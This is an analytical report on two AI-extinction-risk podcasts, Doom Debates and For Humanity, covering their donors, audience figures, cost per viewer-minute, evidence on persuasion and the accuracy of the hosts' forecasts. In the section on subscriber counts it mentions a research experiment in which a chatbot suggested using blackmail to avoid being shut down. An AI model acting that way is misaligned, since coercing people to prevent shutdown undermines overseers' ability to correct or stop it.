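Critics of the wider movement think wealthy donors created it. In a Fortune article (2025), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, described an "inflated ecosystem" that was top-down rather than grassroots. The investor David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, had made a similar complaint. Another interviewee answered that a risk doesn't become less serious because some rich people believe in it.

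That answer deals with the argument about extinction, but listeners may still want to know how independent the hosts are. Weiss-Blatt's description fits Sherman's network fairly well, since an established nonprofit hired him, announced the podcasts and supplied about 80% of the funding he has disclosed. It fits Doom Debates less well, because Shapira was making the same case on Twitter in 2023 without pay and has had almost no money from institutions. But Doom Debates isn't a grassroots movement either, since more than half its donations come from one rich viewer.

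There is no direct evidence that a donor has changed what either host says about the danger. Shapira's P(doom) stayed at about 50% after the first big gift. In 2024 Trazzi told him that presenting the subject as doomers against non-doomers could make the movement look like an "apocalyptic cult". Trazzi decided to donate anyway, and Shapira kept the name and the confrontational style. He has been more open to smaller suggestions. In 2026 a commenter on his fundraising page proposed ending each debate by asking both sides what evidence would change their minds, and Shapira agreed to try it with some guests.

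Donations seem to have changed the format of Doom Debates. In August 2024 Shapira expected to make about two reaction or solo episodes a week and one debate a fortnight, a ratio of four to one. By early 2026, conversations with invited guests outnumbered solo and reaction episodes by at least four to one. Shapira's growing reputation must have helped him find guests, but so did a producer who spends much of his time inviting them. The donations probably made the show fairer, because more of the people Shapira disagrees with came on to answer him.

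The closest thing to evidence that a funder influenced For Humanity is a link to a CAIS page that appeared in its episode notes in August and September 2025, after CAIS had taken up the podcast project. CAIS may have asked for the link, or Sherman may have wanted to help an organisation he agreed with. His later shift towards data centres fits what Peter Sparber and other guests were telling him, and there is no sign that a donor asked for it.

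Donors don't need to ask for anything if the host already says what they believe. The people who give to these shows mostly think AI may kill everyone and want others to hear about it. If Shapira decided the chance was only 2%, some of them would presumably stop giving. He wouldn't lose any income, since he takes no pay, and he has promised to carry on alone if the money runs out, with fewer and rougher episodes. In the same position, Nagel would lose a $120,000 salary. Sherman has a larger team to pay, and founded a charity whose stated purpose is to prevent extinction from AI.

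A show that relied on advertising would need a broad audience, which would give it some reason to sound less like a cause but also a reason to use more frightening headlines. Donors cover nearly all of Shapira's costs, so he can keep the name Doom Debates. In 2024 he told Trazzi that he might switch to a more serious name, such as "AI Safety Roundtable", if he reached 50,000 listens an episode and wanted regular high-profile guests.

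## How many people listen, and does listening change their views?

By August 2026, people were watching more than 20,000 hours of Doom Debates a month on YouTube and downloading over 10,000 podcast episodes. For Humanity had over 150,000 YouTube subscribers by May 2025, but Sherman doesn't seem to have published its viewing hours. No published study appears to have tested whether either show changes its audience's beliefs. The nearest evidence comes from research on news headlines, magazine articles and health campaigns, and from one public debate in Toronto.

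### Audience figures up to September 2026

The Center for AI Safety published the For Humanity figure when it hired Sherman, and said the show had reached it in 18 months. There seems to be no newer count. Shapira has published figures for Doom Debates several times, including in his August appeal.

| Date | Show | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | For Humanity | Over 150,000 YouTube subscribers |
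| By mid-2025 | Doom Debates | 5,000 views an episode, up from 1,000 six months earlier |
| Late 2025 | Doom Debates | 40,000 views a month |
| February 2026 | Doom Debates | About 2,000 watch-hours a video |
| August 2026 | Doom Debates | Over 20,000 YouTube watch-hours and over 10,000 podcast downloads a month |

All these figures predate the public alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Shapira last updated the numbers on the Doom Debates fundraising page five days before the resignation. He already expected a surge of mainstream interest and predicted that his audience would grow by a factor of 10 to 100 within one to three years.

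Shapira's own figures leave it unclear whether the show was on course for that. In *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications* (2026), his February talk to the Frame fellows, he said he posted one video a week and sometimes two. At 2,000 viewing hours per video, that is between about 8,700 and 17,300 hours a month. If the lower figure is right, viewing more than doubled by August, and at that pace it would grow tenfold in under a year and a half. If the higher figure is right, viewing rose by about 15% in six months, and a tenfold rise would take around eight years. His feed had 42 entries by early June, or nearly two a week, which suggests the slower growth. But some of those entries were livestreams and recordings from elsewhere, which may draw fewer viewers than a new debate.

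The median episode lasts an hour and 17 minutes, according to the podcast directory Play Podcasts, so 20,000 hours a month is equivalent to about 15,600 complete viewings, or roughly 2,000 for each of eight episodes. Many more people watch only a small part. Shapira told the fellows that half the audience or more leaves in the first minute, which is why he and his producer spend a couple of hours on that minute. The podcast also reaches people who never open YouTube, though its downloads can include episodes that nobody plays.

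Shapira estimates that people spend about 25 times as much time on the Dwarkesh Podcast, a leading interview show about AI, as on Doom Debates. This makes it harder for him to get the guests he most wants. The head of an AI company can reach far more people interested in AI on the Dwarkesh Podcast, without being questioned at length about why their P(doom) is below 50%.

The audience of Doom Debates is also narrow. In February it was 96% male, and 80% were in the United States, Britain and Canada. Shapira said he wasn't happy about the gender imbalance and attributed it to the online communities where the argument began, which have always been mostly male. Janet Oganah, one of the Frame fellows, reaches a different audience with her TikTok videos about AI and work. About 70% of her audience are women, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn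 on humanity* (2026).

An audience that is 96% male can't represent voters, however large it becomes, which is a problem for Shapira's theory that politicians will take a popular show as a sign of what the people want. The imbalance matters less if the aim is to recruit AI researchers, many of whom are men who already watch long videos about technology. Sherman set out to reach mothers, mechanics and other "regular people", but he hasn't published an audience breakdown that shows whether they are watching.

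### Why subscriber counts mislead

A YouTube channel's subscriber count includes people who once liked something on it but no longer watch, because subscribing takes one click and few people unsubscribe when they lose interest. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many people watch a recent episode.

Advertising makes the subscriber count even harder to interpret. Dads Against AGI, Sherman's first fundraising group, paid to promote short videos that began with a meme or a life tip. Someone who subscribed after seeing one of these videos may have no interest in an hour-long episode with a congressman. For Humanity's 150,000 subscribers could include many such people or very few, and data on watch time would help show which.

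View counts have a similar problem, because podcasters can buy views. In the comments on Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), the podcaster Michaël Trazzi suggested comparing likes with views. He reckons that a video with 20,000 views and 50 likes would have 20 to 40 times as many likes if its viewers had found it for themselves, so a ratio that low suggests the maker paid for most of the views. He said a couple of podcasts about AI risk fitted this pattern, but didn't name them. He didn't object to buying views as such, but complained that people who arrive through an advertisement often don't like the video or do anything afterwards.

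Campaigners can also pay to appear on someone else's channel. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ControlAI, the campaign group where Shapira's producer used to work, had just over 8,000 views across its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with another creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, a popular science programme, got 1.8 million. Those viewers mostly came for a host they already trusted, and a single sponsored video doesn't give ControlAI an audience that will return for the next one. Shapira and Sherman get far fewer viewers per video, but some of them come back every week.

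A video's title can affect the size of its audience as much as its content does. Drew Spartz runs Species, a channel about AI risk with more than 300,000 subscribers. One of his videos, about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, initially flopped. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from further down in the research paper, and the video got 10 million views. The change presumably brought in many people who would otherwise have ignored the video, but the view count doesn't show how much of the argument they stayed for.

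Doom Debates may have 150,000 subscribers too, but the only source for that number is the transcript of the February talk. In the same talk, Shapira says that advertising brings in about $400 a month. Spartz has said that long videos earn roughly $3 to $10 in advertising per thousand views, so $400 would correspond to between 40,000 and 130,000 views a month. The lower end matches what Shapira had reported a few months before. A channel with 150,000 subscribers can have so few views, particularly if its subscribers came through advertising. But the transcript could also be wrong by a factor of ten, so the figure is best left out of comparisons until there is a second source.

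### The price of a viewer-minute

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, who helps Manifund decide which projects to support, and Austin Chen of Manifund tried to work out which AI safety channels gave donors the most for their money. Their model was GiveWell, a group that compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed this measure:

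Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the raw viewer-minutes, the total time people spent watching. Abramovitch used creators' own data where they sent it, and otherwise assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. The other three are his judgements about quality:

- Qa is the value of the audience. An average person anywhere in the world counts as 1, and someone with more influence, money or relevant talent counts for more.
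- Qf is how well the video conveys something important. Abramovitch set the average video by Robert Miles, a long-standing explainer of AI safety, at 1. If a donor would swap four minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, that video scores 0.25.
- Qm is how far the message matches what the donor wants people to hear, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match.

Suppose 10,000 people click on a half-hour video and watch a third of it on average. That makes 100,000 viewer-minutes. With an audience value of 6 and 0.5 for each of the other two factors, the multiplier is 1.5, which gives 150,000 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes. If the video cost $1,000, the donor got 150 of these per dollar.

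This is about the level Abramovitch found for good channels, 150 to 300 per dollar. The best results came from channels that earned money themselves, such as Spartz's and the interview podcast The Cognitive Revolution, and from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts generally did worse. For comparison, he estimated that paying YouTube to promote an existing video buys about 8 raw viewer-minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10.

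Doom Debates came third from bottom. A commenter then re-ranked ten channels in three ways without the quality scores. Doom Debates came last in all three, and the AI Risk Network, Sherman's group, came sixth. The table gives two of these rankings. The combined score accounts for both views and viewer-minutes per dollar, and an average channel would score about 1.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
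|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours | 36 | 1.55 |
| Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| The Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View, Trazzi's podcast | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

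Some of these numbers are wrong. Trazzi pointed out that the 17 million views listed for the Future of Life Institute's podcast were the total for the institute's whole channel, and that the podcast itself had about a million. At the assumed cost of $500,000, that is 2 views per dollar instead of about 35. He also said that the viewing time of his TikTok clips was ten times Abramovitch's estimate. With his corrections to the time and the cost, his score rose from 18 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar to 389, though Abramovitch disputed the new cost. Because corrections can change the results this much, small differences in rank mean very little. But Doom Debates was so far behind the others on views per dollar that its low rank probably wasn't an accident.

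### Doom Debates in 2026

The show's later figures look much better. Twenty thousand hours of viewing a month is 14.4 million minutes a year. Production costs $150,000 a year, so a dollar buys about 96 raw viewer-minutes, 12 times what Abramovitch thought it would buy if spent on YouTube promotion.

Shapira works unpaid, however, and Abramovitch counts unpaid time as a cost because the person could use it for something else. Abramovitch acknowledged that this rule hurt Doom Debates "quite severely". Spartz had valued a year of his own time at $100,000. If Shapira's is worth the same, the cost rises to $250,000 and the result falls to about 58 minutes per dollar. But the calculation leaves out the podcast audience. If listeners played all 10,000 monthly downloads to the end, and each lasted as long as the median episode, the total would rise by nearly two-thirds.

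The 96 minutes for Doom Debates can't be compared directly with Abramovitch's 150 to 300 for a good channel, because only his figures include quality scores. He gave Doom Debates 0.4 for how well it conveys its message. He gave every channel an audience value of at least 2, and the highest, for Miles, was 12. If the message matches the donor's wishes perfectly, 96 raw minutes become 77 adjusted minutes with an audience value of 2, and 461 with a value of 12. For a donor who only half agrees with the message, both results would be half as large. Doom Debates could therefore be well below or well above the good channels, depending on judgements that reasonable donors might make differently.

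The periods also differ. Abramovitch compared each channel's viewing to date with its costs to date, which for a young show includes the months when hardly anyone was watching. The 96 is based on the current rate of viewing and spending, and excludes the cost of reaching that level of viewing.

In his reply to the ranking, Shapira said the same method would have rated the chip maker Nvidia poorly in its first year, because it compares a new project's early results with an old project's mature ones. The commenter who had ranked him last agreed that most of the show's expected value lay in the chance that it would become very popular. Many creators had made similar requests, and Abramovitch had refused them all because anyone can argue that their own project will grow. He was right to do so for a ranking of past results, but a donor deciding whom to fund next does need to consider growth. Whether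 Doom Debates doubled or barely grew between February and August would be a better guide to that than a comparison with Nvidia.

### Are minutes the right thing to count?

Abramovitch's measure gives the hundredth minute someone watches the same value as the first. Several commenters on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* thought this was wrong. One would rather have 100 million people see a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, although the hour adds up to more total minutes. Abramovitch replied that he would prefer the hour if it reached 5 or 6 million people, and asked when anyone had last taken action because of a video less than a minute long.

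Both views have some merit for these podcasts. The first ten minutes of a Doom Debates episode may be enough to teach a newcomer that serious people worry about extinction. A regular viewer's fiftieth episode probably adds little to a belief he already holds. But people seldom change careers or join a campaign after a single video. Abramovitch said it often took one to three years of exposure to the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, before someone made a big career change. Long podcasts may contribute to such decisions in ways that viewing figures don't measure.

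Another objection to the audience scores concerns whom Abramovitch asked. He rated Miles's audience so highly partly because he had asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and everyone mentioned Miles first. He had met nearly all of them at Mox, a coworking and event space in San Francisco, or at a gathering called Taco Tuesday. They are a sensible group to ask about recruiting AI safety researchers, but a poor guide to which videos would persuade a voter in Ohio, which is closer to Sherman's goal.

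Another commenter compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a charity hands out. Nets are useful only because they help people avoid malaria, and likewise time spent watching a podcast is valuable to its makers only if it leads to something else.

The YouTuber Siliconversations measured a result of a 2025 video, which was about how quickly people could email their politicians about AI using a tool built by ControlAI. According to Trazzi, about 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and the much larger channel Rational Animations produced far fewer emails. Trazzi thought the first video succeeded because all of it was about sending the email, while the other mentioned the email alongside a general account of the danger. Emails may not lead to a law, but they are better evidence of influence than viewing time. Shapira and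 Sherman could count emails too, much as Shapira once planned to count the listeners who joined PauseAI.

An episode can also have an effect even if few people see it. Chen gave the example of Shapira's interview with Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, which put Buterin's views on the record and gave him a reason to think about what to do. Shapira says his most influential viewers are on X, and that the head of a major technology company occasionally likes one of his posts. If the show led a few such people to take the risk more seriously, its viewing figures would hardly matter, but a like on X is weak evidence that it has.

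### Evidence that listening changes minds

Some fans of Doom Debates say it has affected them. On the show's fundraising page, one donor wrote that it had taught him "so much", and another that Shapira had inspired him to get more involved in campaigning. A third said he was already writing to his elected representatives. But donors are a show's most enthusiastic viewers, and some of them agreed with Doom Debates before they found it. One wrote that he had always been a fan of Yudkowsky and valued Shapira for making Yudkowsky's ideas clear.

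A proper test wouldn't be difficult to design. Researchers could pay people to watch either an episode or an equally long programme about something else, with a few hundred assigned at random to the episode. A month later they could ask both groups about extinction risk and whether they had done anything about it. Even a survey before and after an episode, like the one at the 2026 Harvard event, would show how many viewers were already convinced.

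The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform the public mainly through newspapers and magazines, has surveyed people about its own work. In a reply to Abramovitch and Chen, its founder said that an average of 22% of respondents changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk after seeing one of the items tested, and that the change lasted. The group mostly tested articles, but also some YouTube videos. It combined the survey results with readership estimates and calculated that it had persuaded about 1.8 million people.

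The total is much less reliable than the percentage. If 22% of readers changed their minds, 1.8 million converts would require more than 8 million readers. The founder based the readership mostly on circulation figures and admitted that they might be too high. Many people who buy a newspaper never open the page with the article, whereas people in a survey have a reason to read what they are given. The survey also has a weakness, because someone who has just read about AI and extinction can guess why the next question is about the same subject.

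The 22% would also be lower among Doom Debates viewers, because fewer of them doubt that AI could cause extinction. If, for example, 80% of viewers already think it could, and an episode persuades 22% of the others, it changes the minds of about 4% of the audience. However, an hour of argument may well persuade a doubter more effectively than a two-minute article.

### Do extinction stories distract from other harms?

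The best experiments on this subject tested a related claim, often made by critics, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as discrimination by biased systems. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and published their hypotheses and methods in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks.

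The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, they worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. Research by the Seismic Foundation had a similar result. The public ranked existential risk lowest among its potential concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The foundation's strategy director advised Sherman to talk about fairness and jobs.

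This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying about extinction leaves less for other problems. It also shows that a few headlines can raise concern about extinction, at least for the length of a survey. Both findings probably apply to people who come across a short clip from one of these shows on social media.

The experimental results apply less well to regular listeners. The experimenters chose what people read, and reading it took moments. A listener to For Humanity chooses the subject and spends an hour on it, perhaps every week for a year, when she could have listened to a programme about biased hiring software. The experimenters also didn't examine how campaigners, journalists and politicians divide their limited time, or test Jacob Ward's objection that talking only about extinction alienates the public. A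 reader who became more worried after seeing a headline might still decline to join a campaign.

### The vote at the Munk Debate

The 2023 Munk Debate on AI is much closer to an episode of Doom Debates, because people chose to attend and listened for well over an hour while both sides answered each other. About 67% of the audience voted beforehand that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and about 64% did afterwards. Under the event's rules the side that gains support wins, so Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell beat Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, although most of the audience still disagreed with the winners.

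Sherman, who later made an episode about the debate, had obvious reasons to dislike the result, but it is very weak evidence of whose arguments were better. A side that starts with two-thirds of the audience has twice as many supporters to lose as the other side. If 10% of each side had switched at random, support for the motion would have fallen from 67% to 63.6%, almost exactly as it did. The result is compatible with many people changing their minds in both directions, or with hardly anyone doing so.

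The Munk Debate suggests that an evenly matched debate won't necessarily make an audience more worried. Doom Debates is less evenly matched, since Shapira has rehearsed his replies and chooses the order of the questions. This could make his episodes more persuasive than the Munk Debate, but viewers who notice the imbalance may discount what they hear. He could find out by asking viewers to vote before and after each debate, which would cost almost nothing, although he would need to publish how many people began on each side.

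### Does frightening people work?

Shapira defends fearmongering, which psychologists have studied for decades, mostly in health campaigns. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 groups with over 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations compared with a milder message or none. That means about 61% of the people who got the frightening message would score above the average for those who didn't. They found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired.

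These findings are more encouraging for the hosts than the common belief that frightened people stop listening. But the studies mostly measured people who had already received the message, while podcast listeners can stop at any moment. Inken, a German Frame fellow, told Shapira that when she tells people everyone is going to die within two years, they scroll past or get angry. Experiments that require participants to read a leaflet would miss the people who scroll past.

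The detailed findings of *Appealing to Fear* are also less encouraging than its average result. Frightening messages worked better when they told people that they were able to do what was recommended. They worked better for actions that people need to take only once, such as getting vaccinated, than for actions they must keep repeating. They also had more effect on groups with a larger share of women, so they may work less well for a show whose audience is 96% male. An earlier review by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) had stricter criteria and so included only a few experiments. It found that a threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to do something about it.

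The average effect in health research is likely to be too high an estimate of how much these podcasts change what listeners do. Smokers can lower their own risk of cancer by quitting, but listeners can't do the same for their risk of extinction from AI, because one person's letter or protest hardly changes what the companies do. The average may be a better guide to listeners' attitudes, which can change even if they have no solution.

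On this evidence, Shapira's approach has a weakness. He gives listeners a strong reason to be afraid but admits he doesn't know which action would help most. Sherman's suggestion that people ask their council to refuse a data centre resembles the advice that worked in the health studies. It is a single request to people who can grant it, even if refusing one data centre does very little to prevent extinction.

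## Do the shows trade accuracy for urgency?

Shapira told the hosts of The Bayesian Conspiracy in July 2025 that the world has a shortage of "calibrated fear", meaning fear in proportion to the danger. He compared fear of AI to a fever, which is unpleasant but helps the body fight an infection. One of the hosts, Eneasz Brodski, had seen people become depressed after accepting the argument for doom. Shapira asked him whether he would snap his fingers and give 95% of the world's population a P(doom) of 95%, and Brodski said he might not. Shapira said he would give everyone the figure he thinks is correct, which is 50%. By that standard, a show that left its audience at 95% would have misinformed them.

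Critics accuse the shows of getting facts wrong, which is the easiest charge to check. They also say the shows put precise numbers on guesses and can't correct themselves because their purpose is to alarm people.

### Do the makers of AI admit it could kill everyone in "2-10 years"?

The AI Risk Network tells potential listeners to For Humanity that the makers of AI openly admit their work could kill all humans "in as soon as 2-10 years". This is partly true. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability or date. That October Dario Amodei of Anthropic told an interviewer he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. His figure included people misusing AI and disasters short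 of extinction.

The ten-year figure also has some support. When OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence in July 2023, it wrote that such AI could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. Two years is much harder to justify. The closest prediction by the head of an AI company was Elon Musk's. When Shapira discussed him in December 2023, Musk was forecasting human-level AI within three years, but he was predicting what AI would be able to do, not when it would kill anyone. Shapira also recalled that Musk had predicted in 2014 that such AI would arrive by 2019.

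Sherman could accurately say that several heads of AI companies think AI could cause human extinction, and that OpenAI thought the kind of AI that might do it could arrive by 2030. That is alarming enough. The existing line also counts years from whenever it is said, so by June 2026 the same words meant 2028 to 2036.

### Three claims by Shapira

In April 2026 Shapira reissued his appearance on Jubilee, with notes saying that AI labs admit they are on the path to a superintelligence they don't know how to control, "which implies we're all about to die". His description of the labs is fair, at least for OpenAI, which wrote in its 2023 announcement that it had no solution yet for controlling such a system. But this doesn't imply that we're all about to die, because the labs may learn to control a superintelligence in time, or may decide not to build one. Shapira himself gives humanity an even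 chance of surviving, so he can't believe the statement literally.

Shapira has also exaggerated how AI compares with other dangers. In the December 2023 interview, he put the chance of nuclear doom over the rest of the century at 15%, or perhaps 20%, then said the probability of doom from AI was "10 to 100 times greater". Even ten times 15% is 150%, which is impossible. His own estimates for AI were 50% by 2040 and 60–70% by 2060, which made doom from AI between two and five times as likely as nuclear doom. He reissued the interview on Doom Debates in May 2026 and invited viewers to judge whether his answers had held up.

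Two months earlier, Shapira had told viewers that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made him "700% faster" at his day job, and that there were now seven of him at his company. Seven times as fast is 600% faster, not 700%. More seriously, the number was an impression rather than a measurement, since he introduced it with "if I had to put a number on it". He offered it in a segment on whether a rapid AI takeoff had already begun, where a real measurement would be valuable.

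Shapira rejects some frightening stories. He told Brodski and Steven Zuber that he doesn't warn people about killer drones, because those will probably be fine as long as they have an off button. He also said that, according to the best climate models, global warming is very unlikely to cause human extinction. He exaggerates mostly in summaries, comparisons and titles, and is more careful when an opponent is there to object. In March 2026 he titled one episode "I'm Watching AI Take Everyone's Job", but about ten weeks later he argued on Warning Shots that AI would keep raising wages for now.

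### Is 50% more than a guess?

Nobody can check a P(doom) the way they can check a 50% forecast of rain, by counting how often it rained on days with that forecast, because extinction can't happen repeatedly. Theo Jaffee, who interviewed Shapira in December 2023, told him that the physicist David Deutsch had mocked the method of estimating P(doom) as picking a number between zero and one that isn't too close to either.

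In reply, Shapira compared his 10–90% range to the spread of results from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a model thousands of times with randomly varied inputs. In one of his mental models, the world coordinates to stop AI. In another, the world develops AI as fast as it can and an AI rapidly improves itself. He combines many such models to get his 50%.

This explains how he can give both 50% and a range of 10% to 90% without contradicting himself. But he hadn't run a simulation, and he didn't say how likely he thought each model was. Suppose there are only two models, with a 10% chance of doom if governments coordinate and a 90% chance if they don't. P(doom) is then 50% if the two are equally likely, 30% if coordination is three times as likely as failure, and 70% if failure is three times as likely as coordination. In this example, a guess about politics changes the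 answer by 40 percentage points, and expertise in AI would do little to improve that guess.

Many decisions don't require an exact probability. The programmer Casey Muratori asked Shapira on the show whether he would drive to work every day in a car with a 0.1% chance of crashing and destroying the Earth. Shapira said he wouldn't. The risk is larger than the example makes it seem, because someone who made that drive on 250 working days would have a 22% chance of ending the world within a year. But few people would accept even a single drive. A listener who would want AI companies to stop at a 1% risk of extinction doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 10% or 50%.

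Shapira largely agrees, which is why he lets guests stop at a P(doom) of 10%. But in February 2026 he told the Frame fellows that a figure under 10% was "kinda crazy at this point". He reasoned that superintelligence was coming in the next two years, and probably no more than ten.

Shapira was calling a lot of people crazy. Half or more of the AI researchers in Katja Grace's 2023 survey answered 5% or less, though some may have raised their estimates since. People can also reach a low figure without being dismissive, as Matthew Adelstein did when he worked through the argument one step at a time and arrived at 2.6%. Shapira's distrust of that method justifies disputing the estimate but doesn't justify calling it crazy.

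### Has Shapira's figure moved?

Shapira put the chance of doom at 50% by 2040 in December 2023 and again in July 2025. In February 2026 he told the Frame fellows it was about 50% over roughly twenty years, or by about 2046. His 2023 estimates imply a chance of around 53–56% by 2046, so the change is too small to matter. A few months later he was still discussing life with a 50% P(doom).

The reasons behind the number have changed much more. By July 2025 he had accepted gradual disempowerment as another way for things to go wrong, which should have raised his total. By mid-2026 he seemed to think rapid self-improvement much less likely than before, which should have lowered it. The two changes could have cancelled out, but more likely 50% is a label for "I really don't know, but it's high", and ordinary evidence doesn't affect it.

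In 2023 Shapira told Jaffee that he was more likely to move towards Yudkowsky's estimate of about 99.5% than away from it. He acknowledged a rationalist principle that someone who expects to be persuaded should change their mind straight away, but said he wasn't comfortable going all the way. His estimate has not moved noticeably since, as AI has become far more capable and mostly continued to behave well. Listeners won't learn much from his headline figure about whether this year's news has made doom more likely.

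### Forecasts and corrections

Shapira brought up his worst forecast himself. After friends told him in 2023 that they were laying people off because of chatbots, he predicted that US unemployment would rise by at least two percentage points, from about 4% to 6%, by the middle of 2025. It didn't, and he told Brodski and Zuber that he had definitely been proved wrong. He then asked himself whether he would update his view and answered, "Nope, I'm going to just double down."

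He may have been partly joking, but he repeated the forecast and made it vaguer. He now expected unemployment to "really spike" in two years, or maybe three, four or five, though it felt to him more like one or two. This time he didn't say how large the rise would be, so he could count almost any sharp increase before mid-2030 as a success. His original mistake was to assume that what was happening at his friends' companies would soon happen across the whole economy, and moving the deadline back doesn't correct it.

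In the same conversation, Shapira said that viewing of Doom Debates had just passed 30,000 hours a month and was doubling about every three months. At that rate, it would have reached 480,000 hours a month by July 2026. In August 2026 he reported just over 20,000 hours a month on YouTube. The 2025 figure may have included something extra, such as podcast listening, but the doubling clearly didn't last. He used the trend to argue that the show would soon be popular, and he uses similar trends to argue that superintelligence is near. Extrapolating AI's progress has so far been much more reliable than extrapolating the growth of his audience.

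Shapira has also declared himself right. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, discussed open-source AI and regulation with the podcaster Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*. Shapira answered him for more than two and a half hours in Doom Debates' *Liron Reacts to Martin Casado's AI Claims* (2024). He said Casado thought "AI" was basically a buzzword for statistical models and simulations, and so expected only incremental progress and no existential threat. Shapira replied that intelligence is the ability to hit tiny, valuable targets in an enormous space of possibilities, and that AI was already getting close to human level.

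In May 2026 Shapira announced that his side of the argument had been "aging well". But Doom Debates' *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities* (2026) is the 2024 episode with a new title and a new introduction to the notes. A proper review would have gone through the claims one by one. Shapira was right about the pace of progress. AI agents now carry out long programming projects, and Casado himself has since said that AI is fundamentally changing what it means to be a software engineer. Their disagreement about extinction is still as open as it was in 2024, because neither man expected extinction by 2026.

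| Claim | Who and when | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment will rise by at least two points by mid-2025 | Shapira, 2023 | Wrong |
| AI will advance much faster than Casado expects | Shapira, July 2024 | Right |
| Unemployment will "really spike", probably within one or two years | Shapira, July 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Doom Debates' viewing is doubling every three months | Shapira, July 2025 | The trend didn't last |
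| Superintelligence is coming within two years, and probably within ten | Shapira, February 2026 | Open until 2028 or 2036 |
| There is a 75–80% chance of doom within two to five years | Sherman, April 2026 | Open until 2028 to 2031 |

These results are too few to show whether either host is a good forecaster, but they do show that Shapira admits specific errors. He also publicises them. One livestream in May 2026 had a segment called "Liron Loses $10K", and another, on 15 May, had "Liron Caught Rationalizing!?" in its title. Few campaigners would advertise that they might have been fooling themselves. That title would also attract viewers who enjoy seeing a host caught out, though, and his P(doom) was the same afterwards. He also promotes his successes. On 1 May Shapira (2026) had a segment on a forecast of AI capabilities that had come true, followed by one on a rise in Google's shares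 that he said he had predicted.

Shapira's belief about extinction is much harder to correct than a forecast about jobs. He said that if ten years passed with little progress, he would change his estimate of when superhuman AI will arrive, but not his view that it will probably be fatal. This is logical, since a delay wouldn't test what happens after such AI exists. But it means that he would have no reason to stop warning people if AI merely progressed more slowly than he expected.

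Sherman's show faced a smaller test at the end of May 2026, with Jon Billow's argument that equipment shortages would hold up the AI companies. The AI Risk Network published the argument prominently, presented it as possible good news, and told readers to multiply whatever timeline they had been given by five to seven. Billow had said only that a project a company promises in one year might take five to seven. Applied to Sherman's own forecast of two to five years, that factor gives 10 to 35 years. A few days later the network was still promoting the show with "2-10 years".

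Shapira clearly put urgency first in June 2026, after the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable model. He said he was happy about the ban, even though he thought the official reasoning was poor, because he badly wanted the government to be willing to act on AI. He was open about this, so he didn't mislead anyone. But supporting a bad argument for a useful result is still risky, both because his second mission is to improve public debate and because officials could also lift the ban for a bad reason.

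### The case that superintelligence is a fantasy

All this assumes that superintelligence is a real prospect. If it isn't, even a carefully calibrated P(doom) estimates the risk from something fictional. Jerry Kaplan rejects the assumption in an interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026). Kaplan completed one of the first PhDs in AI in 1979, co-founded several technology companies and teaches at Stanford. He called the public debate "a real clown show" and said the idea that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity is complete nonsense. He would rather people worried about cybersecurity and product liability.

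Other critics focus on money and on the people who tell these stories. Zitron (2026) argues in *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands* that excitement about OpenAI and Anthropic has created a risk to world debt markets that the public may end up paying for. The science writer Adam Becker argues that technology billionaires treat science fiction as a plan for the future. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that people can spend so long working out what a superintelligence would do that they forget they only assumed it would exist.

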